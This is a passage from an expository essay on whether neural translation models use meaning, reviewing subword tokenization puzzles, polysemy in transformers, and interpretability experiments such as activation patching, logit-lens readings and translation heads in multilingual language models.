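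Here the pieces happen to be meaningful, but the program counts only letters. It would cut "deer" into "d", "e" and "er". A real system trained on about 100 million sentence pairs split "periodontist", a dentist who treats gums, into "period", "on", "t" and "ist". It still produced the correct French word, in the pieces "par", "od", "ont" and "iste".

This is a puzzle for anyone who thinks translation carries over the meanings of the parts. "Period" contributes nothing to the meaning of "periodontist", just as "nine" contributes nothing to "canine", an example Balashov takes from Quine and the philosopher David Kaplan. The inventors of the method had expected no benefit from meaningless pieces.

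Balashov considers two ways to give such pieces a meaning. Wlodek Zadrozny proved in 1994 that one can always assign something to every string so that the meaning of a whole follows from its parts. But the proof gives even synonyms different values, so critics doubt that the values are meanings. Ron Artstein starts from ordinary speech, where people say "ortho and periodontists" and someone might insist that he brought home a stalagMITE, not a stalactite. Artstein suggests that "mite" stands for its own sound, and "stalag" for a function that turns the sound "mite" into the meaning of "stalagmite" and the sound "tite" into that of "stalactite". Balashov finds this suggestive but doesn't defend it.

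Balashov ends with three options. The first is that if networks can translate well by mapping meaningless pieces to each other, then perhaps meaning can't be defined as whatever good translation preserves. The second is to deny that networks really translate, which he thinks is becoming hard to maintain. The third and most controversial is to give up the sharp line between meaningful and meaningless strings and treat meaning as a matter of degree, with several dimensions that depend on the task. He leaves the choice open, so he doesn't say at what size of unit meaning begins.

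The puzzle is less severe than it looks because the pieces are only the input. The encoder combines their vectors, and by the later layers the four vectors for "periodontist" could together carry information about a kind of dentist. In a similar result for grammar, Belinkov and colleagues found that the state at a word's last piece predicted its grammatical form better than the average over all its pieces did, probably because the network had combined the pieces by then.

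### One stored vector for several senses

Ordinary ambiguous words pose a related problem. Transformers, which have replaced recurrent networks, start with one stored vector for each token and use attention to adjust it to the context. Suppose the first number in a vector stands for geology and the second for music, and the stored vector for "rock" is (1, 1). If attention averages this with (0, 2) from a nearby "guitar", "rock" becomes (0.5, 1.5). A nearby "cliff" contributing (2, 0) would instead make it (1.5, 0.5).

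*Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) compares this with theories of how people store words with several senses. In one theory, a word has a single core meaning that context modifies, while in another it has no core, only a region in a continuous space of meanings. Transformers combine the two, since they start from a stored vector and can move it to any of countless positions.

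Transformers also treat two kinds of ambiguity alike. The senses of "book", an object that can fall on someone's toe and a text that can be heartbreaking, are closely related, while those of "bank" are unrelated. Most theorists want to distinguish these cases, and people process them differently, but a transformer starts with a single stored vector for each word in both cases. In BERT, a Google language model from 2018, the nearest neighbours of the stored vector for "rock" include "stone" and "boulder", but also "pop" and "punk".

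On this account, "period" in "periodontist" is another use of an ambiguous token. The same stored vector is used for full stops, historical eras and gum specialists, and the network uses the neighbouring tokens to adjust it towards the right sense. A token can therefore contribute without having a fixed meaning, as long as its vector gives the network a starting point to adjust. This makes Balashov's third option more plausible.

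Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret sentences and asks what theory of meaning they would then embody, so none of this shows that they represent meaning. Translation can test part of this assumption. French uses "livre" for both senses of "book", but it uses "roche" for the stone and "rock" for the music. If an experimenter replaced the vector for "rock" in a sentence about guitars with one from a sentence about cliffs, and the French changed from "rock" to "roche", the network would be using the vector to distinguish the senses.

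## Changing internal states to find out how language models translate

Replacing the vector for "rock" to see whether the French changes is an example of activation patching. A state from the network's run on one text, S, takes the place of the matching state in its run on another text, T:

h(T) ← h(S)

The run on T then continues as usual, and the experimenter compares its output with that of an untouched run.

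Unlike probing, patching tests use directly, because replacing a state that the network ignores changes nothing.

A changed output doesn't by itself show what the copied state carried. If a patch turns a Chinese translation into an English one, it may have carried a new meaning or only a signal to write English. The better experiments therefore compare patches that differ in only one respect. Most of them use open models, because researchers need access to the internal states. These models are probably much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

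### Llama 2 and the English word in the middle

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the common assumption that language models trained mainly on English translate everything into English first. The tests used Llama 2, a family of models from Meta whose training text was 89.7 per cent English and 0.13 per cent Chinese.

They didn't change any states but read them with a method called the logit lens. After its last layer, a language model compares its state h with a stored vector u for each token t in its vocabulary. The closer the match, the more probable the token:

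P(t) ∝ exp(uₜ · h)

The logit lens applies this step to the states in earlier layers, as though the model had to answer at once. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with "fleur" (flower). In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens produced no suitable word in the first half. It favoured the English word, in this case "flower", from about layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese "花" only in the last ten layers. English also came first when the model only had to repeat a German, French or Russian word.

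Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to others, over the explanation that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese. An invented example shows how the lens could favour an English word for this reason. Each vector has two numbers, the first for the language and the second for the concept of a flower. The stored vector for "flower" is (1, 2) and the one for "花" is (−1, 1). The second number is larger for "flower" because the model has seen much more English and connects English words more strongly with concepts. A state of (0, 1) belongs to neither language, but it gives "flower" a score of 2 and "花" a score of 1, so the lens assigns them 73 and 27 per cent. If later layers change the state to (−1, 1), the scores are reversed.

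They also found that much of each middle-layer state pointed in directions with little effect on the next word, so the state held more than an English word. But the lens can only output words, so it would output "flower" whether the state represented that word or a concept close to it. It also doesn't show whether the later layers depend on what it decodes.

### Lemons and books

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, turned to patching to find out. They ran a version of Llama 2 with 32 layers on two prompts, one asking for the Italian translation of the German word for "book" and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They then copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second, at one layer at a time. What the model wrote depended on the layer:

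| Layer of the patch | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian ("limone") |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian ("libro") |

Up to layer 11, the copied state made no difference. From layer 12 it carried the output language but not the concept, so the model wrote the word for the second prompt's concept in the first prompt's language. A few layers later it carried both. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study by Constanza Fierro and others in which models recalling facts determined the concept before the language.

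Two designs would produce this pattern. In the first, the model represents the concept separately from the language and then looks up the word for it in the output language. In the second, the model has separate states for "book in German" and "book in Spanish", and a different mapping from each language to each of the others.

To decide between them, the researchers took the states for "book" from five prompts with different input and output languages and averaged them. If each state is the sum of a concept part c and a language part ℓ, the average is

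c + (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ + ℓ₄ + ℓ₅) / 5,

which leaves the concept intact. If the states are separate codes, the average should be a muddle that no mapping can use.

They replaced the state for the French "citron" with this average, starting from an early layer, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "book". The word was even more probable than with a state from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages didn't have this effect, so the benefit must have come from combining languages. The researchers found the same improvement in other models, including Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B.

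The result strongly favours the first design but doesn't quite rule out the second. A state made up of thousands of numbers can hold several codes at once without much interference. If a model had separate mappings from German, Dutch and Spanish into Chinese, each might respond to its own share of the average, and all of them would raise the probability of the same word. This explanation is less likely because each mapping would have to work with a signal at a fifth of its usual strength.

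In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asked for a definition. The model's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it gave when asked directly, or slightly closer, even when the states came from translation prompts. The same state can therefore lead to a word in one task and a description of the thing in another, which a code that only paired words would not need to do.

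The concepts were simple, and most were things one could draw. The researchers point out that they didn't test words without an equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### The opposite of "small"

In 2025, Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers broke the model's internal states down into features, which are directions that each tend to be active for one recognisable kind of input. They found that the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with other features that depended on the language.

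The researchers then changed the three components one at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the sentence was in. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", it gave the word for "cold". Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

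This result is stronger in one respect than a swap of lemons and books, because the model applied a relation between concepts and the researchers could change the relation and the concept separately. An internal state that takes part in such relations has at least a small conceptual role.

There are several reasons for caution. The researchers had to make the inserted features several times stronger than normal, which put the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. The step from "small" to "large" depended on attention, which their method couldn't trace. English also seemed to be the default, since the shared features for "large" promoted the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one. The experiments tested one family of short sentences about size and temperature, so they are weak evidence of how the model translates a paragraph.

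In preliminary work reported in *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic later compared English and French versions of whole paragraphs. The two versions shared more active features in the last sentence than in the first. Unrelated paragraphs shared fewer in the last sentence, so position in the text can't explain the increase. The model may build up a fuller shared representation as it processes the text. However, this comparison shows only which features are present.

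Language features seem to have most of their influence near the end of the network. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small set of them in the final layers helps determine the output language. By changing these features, the researchers could suppress one language and substitute another.

### How shared concepts emerge during training

A model might first learn each language separately and merge the concepts later. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a stage in EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on European languages. The researchers applied the averaging experiment to 26 of the copies that EuroLLM's developers had saved throughout training.

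In their example, the prompt asks for the French translation of "seelik", the Estonian word for "skirt". The researchers replace the state for "seelik" with an average of states for "mill", taken from translations between other languages, and the model should then write "moulin". They used nearly 400 nouns and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right. From early in training, these patched translations were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or more accurate, for most pairs of languages.

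They also tried states from a prompt in which the model merely copied English words. If English concepts had formed first and other languages had joined them later, these states should have worked much better in the early copies. They worked slightly better than the averages from other languages when the output was English, but no better when it was Russian or Chinese, so a separate English stage seems unlikely. However, the training text contained translations throughout, so the result doesn't show that concepts would merge as early without them.

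Native speakers then checked the answers and found that some apparent improvements were not better translations in the usual sense. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". Without the patch, the model translated it as "avocado", but the answer on the list was "attorney". With the averaged state, it wrote "attorney". Most other languages have separate words for the two, so the average contained only one sense. In other cases, the patch stopped the model from copying a French word that looks English, such as "tour", which should have been translated as "tower".

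This weakens the claim that averaging improves translation, including in the earlier experiments. But it is fairly good evidence about what the states contain. If a state leads to "attorney" even though "avocat" is in the prompt, it contains one sense of the word and not just the word itself.

Wrong answers were more often related to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "arrow" for "archer", than unrelated. States for similar concepts apparently lie close together, though this is also true of word vectors learned only from neighbouring words.

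The amount of sharing depends on how the training text is arranged. In *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on English and one other language. They used a language model to summarize each English document in one sentence and a dedicated translation model to translate the summary. They trained one model with each translated summary directly before its English document, another with the same summaries as separate documents, and a third without summaries.

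They took each model's internal state for one Japanese word, such as "cat", from a prompt to copy that word and inserted it into a prompt to translate another word, such as "region", into English. The model trained on paired summaries wrote the English for the inserted word in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for the model trained on separate summaries and 39.8 per cent for the one trained without summaries. Paired summaries also led to better results than separate ones from English into Japanese and in both directions for Hindi and Bengali.

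Two of the models were trained on the same text in a different arrangement, so the difference is probably due to seeing the same content in both languages within one document. This fits Balashov's view that translations placed close together help a model connect what it learns from separate texts. It also shows that the same kind of network can share its internal states between languages to different degrees, depending on its training.

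### Heads that start a translation

A sentence is harder to swap than a noun because its content is spread over many tokens. Researchers have instead looked for the attention heads that matter most in translating sentences. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, divided translation into writing in the right language and writing something equivalent to the source. Their prompts contained five sentences with translations, then a new sentence to translate, but no instruction. They made two corrupted versions of these prompts. One used correct translations in a mixture of languages, so the prompt didn't show which language to use. The other replaced the translations with random sentences in the right language, so nothing indicated that the task was translation.

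The researchers ran each spoiled prompt and replaced the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts. They then measured

Δ = log P(correct token, head replaced) − log P(correct token, head unchanged).

If the replacement raises the probability of the correct token from 10 to 40 per cent, for example, Δ is log 4, or about 1.4. A high value means that the head supplies information missing from the spoiled prompt.

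Only five to ten heads, less than 1 per cent of the total, had a large effect of either kind. They were mostly the same heads in all 20 directions between English and ten other languages. The two groups were largely separate. Of the heads in the top 5 per cent for language or equivalence, only 13 per cent were in the top 5 per cent for both.

The researchers tested whether these heads could start a translation. They gave Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, a source sentence as a question with the answer left blank. The prompt didn't mention translation or any language. While the model wrote its answer, they added the average outputs of the top 1 per cent of heads from each group. The model then translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Adding the outputs of only one group gave poor results.

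Switching heads off confirmed that the language heads and translation heads have different functions. Without the top 1 per cent of the language heads, translations from English mixed several languages within a sentence. Without the translation heads, the model often repeated the source or translated it badly. When the target was English, the output stayed in English whichever heads the researchers switched off, so English again seems to be the model's default output language.

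The average outputs of the translation heads for one pair of languages could usually start a translation between another pair, as long as the language heads supplied the right target language. Wolof, a West African language that the model handles badly, was an exception.

The researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts with different sentences, so the average can't contain the meaning of any one of them. It works more like an instruction to write an equivalent of the source sentence, whatever it is. The study's title, which refers to separating meaning from language, is therefore easy to misunderstand. A program that only mapped forms to forms would also need a signal to start translating and another for the target language. The study explains how a model recognises and begins the task, but it leaves open whether translation goes through a representation of the sentence's meaning.

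### Three tests of the interlingua hypothesis

Brinton and colleagues addressed this more directly. Their interlingua hypothesis is that a language model converts a source sentence into features that don't belong to any language or task, then produces the target sentence from them. Such a model wouldn't need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages. They tested three predictions of the hypothesis on models with three to eight billion parameters.

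The first prediction was that a model's ability in each language on its own should determine how well it translates between them. The researchers measured ability with GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, in 18 languages. They then fitted the formula

BLEU = a × (source-language score) + b × (target-language score) + c.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the formula explained 73.9 per cent of the variation in BLEU between pairs. Adding a term for the product of the two scores raised this to just 74.1 per cent. For Aya 23 8B, the formula explained 51 per cent with or without the extra term. Tests of grammar explained at most about a third of the variation in BLEU.

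The hypothesis predicts this, but so do other explanations. A model trained on more text in a language will probably be better at both answering questions in it and translating it. The same formula could fit just as well if the model had learned a separate mapping for every language pair, and the quality of each mapping depended on how much text in the two languages the model was trained on.

The extra term is also a weak test for mechanisms specific to one language pair. It is the product of the two languages' scores, so it has the same value for Portuguese and Spanish as for any two unrelated languages with the same scores. It doesn't measure how closely the languages are related or how many translations between them the model has seen.

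A second analysis partly avoids this problem. It predicts the score for each language pair by adding one number for the source language and another for the target language to an overall average. So if translations from French score 10 points higher into English than into Turkish, translations from Hindi should too. These predictions explained 93.2 per cent of the variation in scores for Llama and 87.9 per cent for Aya. The remaining variation includes noise and any advantage that particular pairs have. Because each language's numbers come from the translation scores themselves, this analysis doesn't show what makes a language easy or difficult.

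The target language affected scores far more than the source language did. For Llama, the variance in average scores was 9.3 times as large between target languages as between source languages. Writing a language may be harder for the model than reading it. However, good translations into languages with many word endings tend to score lower on BLEU, and the researchers accept that the difference may be due to the measure.

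### Shared heads

The second prediction was that translation and other tasks should use some of the same components. Brinton and colleagues looked for attention heads that make the correct translation r more probable when the model has read the right source sentence than when it has read a different one:

M = log P(r | right source) − log P(r | wrong source).

They estimated how much each head contributes to M. This is closer to a test of content than the spoiled prompts are, because the two prompts specify the same task and language and differ only in the sentence to translate.

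Several of Llama's heads were among the 20 most influential in all 56 translation directions between the eight languages, and each usually pushed the same way, either toward or away from the correct translation. On average, the ten most influential heads had about five times as much effect as in a control where neither source sentence matched r.

The researchers then switched off the ten heads that contributed most to correct translations into each language. BLEU fell by roughly twice as much as when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model also got worse at telling right from wrong answers in GlobalMMLU, by more than it did with random heads switched off. The effect on a grammar test was smaller.

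The finding that a head works for every pair of languages counts against 56 separate translation mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the head moves the same content for every language. The head might look up the relevant part of the source sentence and pass it on in a French form for French and a Turkish form for Turkish. Showing that the content is shared would require patching the output of such a head from a run on a Turkish sentence into a run on a French one.

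The damage to question answering has a similar weakness as evidence. Translating a sentence and answering a question both require the model to find information earlier in the prompt, so the heads might help find that information without representing what either text means. The researchers also measured the heads only at the last token before the translation, so they could have missed computation the model does while processing the source.

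### Learning Xhosa without translations

The third and most surprising prediction is that if a model already has shared features and is good at English, training it on more text in a rare language should be enough to improve its translation from that language into English. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a language of southern Africa. They trained one copy of each model on separate texts, 80 per cent in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German, and another copy on pairs of Xhosa and English sentences.

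| BLEU | Before | After separate texts | After sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya 3B, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, French to English | 43.27 | 42.28 | 38.87 |

Llama gained 7.97 points from separate texts and 8.04 from sentence pairs, so it could make almost all of the improvement without translations. With separate texts, TinyAya achieved 73 per cent of the gain it made with sentence pairs.

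This is the best of the three tests, because text in one language doesn't directly teach a mapping to another. The model must have connected what it learned about Xhosa to something it already had. A rival explanation requires that the model already had a mapping from Xhosa to English and only needed to read Xhosa better to use it. This is close to the hypothesis itself, except that the existing mapping might link words to words.

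The comparison may overstate how well separate texts work relative to sentence pairs. Training on sentence pairs lowered Llama's French-to-English score by more than four points, while training on separate texts lowered it by only one. So the sentence pairs may have damaged the model in ways that partly hid their benefit for Xhosa, and better pairs might have helped more. The models also had prior training. Llama could already translate some Xhosa, and its original training may well have included translations. The researchers make no claim about how shared features first arise, and they allow that this may require translations.

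Brinton and colleagues think language models probably translate using a mixture of mechanisms, of which the interlingua is only one. Earlier work had found components that seem to be specific to translating words.

### Patches from unrelated sentences

None of these three tests moved the content of one sentence into the translation of another. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, came closer. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as a sentence it might translate well into English from Hindi but not from Kashmiri. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time.

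If the translation improves, the copied state may have supplied the content of the sentence, or only something all successful prompts have in common, such as a signal to write English. The researchers therefore repeated each patch with a state from an unrelated sentence and with the average state from all successful prompts.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patching in the internal state from a successful translation into English began to have an effect at layers 15 and 16. When the model had failed to translate a sentence into another language, the patch made it translate into English instead. At layer 16, the chrF++ score against an English reference rose by 28.5 points, but it rose by exactly as much in a control where the state came from an unrelated sentence. The patch therefore transferred only the output language at this stage. Without the control, a reader could easily have mistaken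 the higher score for evidence that the patch transferred meaning.

One layer later, at layer 17, the score began to depend on where the patch came from. When both prompts asked for the same target language, a matching state raised the score by 1.8 points and an unrelated one lowered it by 2.4. So the state at this layer did carry some information about the particular sentence. But the gain is small, and the state comes from the point at which the model is about to write its first word, so it may contain little more than how the translation should begin.

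A reading test gave a larger effect. The model answered multiple-choice questions that it got right in one language and mostly wrong in another. With matching states, accuracy rose from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17. With unrelated states, it stayed near 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Here too, the copied state could have produced this result by containing only the correct letter, without an understanding of the passage, and by layer 17 the patched model usually gave the same answer as the run from which the state came.

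Other target languages took effect later than English. The researchers found the same order in two more models:

| Model | Layers | English | Content | Specific target language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The stages were less distinct in Llama, where a matching state was already slightly better than an unrelated one at layer 13. The last column is for closely related targets, such as Swedish and the Norwegian written standard Nynorsk, where patches changed the language in at most about one case in eight.

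The same study has a clear example of the difference between information being present in a model and the model using it. In Gemma's later layers, a few features distinguished Swedish from Nynorsk very well. Someone who had only looked for features would have given these the most weight, but changing them at the last token didn't change which of the two languages the model wrote. Adding a single direction to the state produced the switch to English, but none of the small sets of features the researchers tried did.

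Qian and Scherrer stress that a patch with no effect doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, which may be stored at other tokens or spread over several layers. This also applies to content, because the model probably stores most of what it computes about a source sentence at that sentence's tokens, and a patch at the last token doesn't change what is stored there.

### How far up the ladder the results reach

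For common nouns, the evidence supports the second claim on the ladder, that a system translates using a state shared between languages. When researchers replace a model's state for "lemon" with one for "book", the model produces the word for "book" in whatever language the prompt calls for, even if the replacement state was taken from text in other languages. A system that mapped French words directly to Chinese ones would have no shared state to replace.

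The state could still be a code for an English word, as the logit lens might suggest. The French "rive" translates as "bank", which in English can also mean a financial bank. If the model passed on only the English word, it should sometimes write the Chinese for a financial bank when translating "rive". If a state reliably produced the word for a river bank in many languages, it would have to carry more than the English word. The cases of "avocat" suggest that the states do distinguish senses, but they don't test a word whose English translation is ambiguous.

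For whole sentences, the second claim is plausible but unproved. The Xhosa result is hard to explain if every pair of languages has its own mapping, and the shared heads are also evidence against separate mappings. But the translation heads carry information about the task rather than the message being translated, and the patches at the last token transferred only a little content. A direct test would take the states for every token of "Houses are constructed out of brick" and insert them while the model translates a Russian sentence about roads. If the model then wrote in French, Irish and Korean that houses are made of brick, and not that brick is made of houses, the states would carry the relations between the words as well as the topic.

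The experiments provide some evidence for the third claim, conceptual role. A state from a translation prompt can lead the model to produce a definition, and the features for "small" can lead it to produce the opposite or a synonym. Translation alone doesn't require these relations, but they are very simple. None of the experiments tested whether a state for a sentence such as "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" leads the model to the conclusions a reader would draw.

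Patching alone can't establish the fourth claim, reference. It shows what a state does inside the network, but reference also depends on how the state is connected to actual lemons and books. A state that stood only for the way people use the word "lemon" would have the same effects in all these experiments. The experiments also don't test the fifth claim, that the system has the felt experience of understanding.
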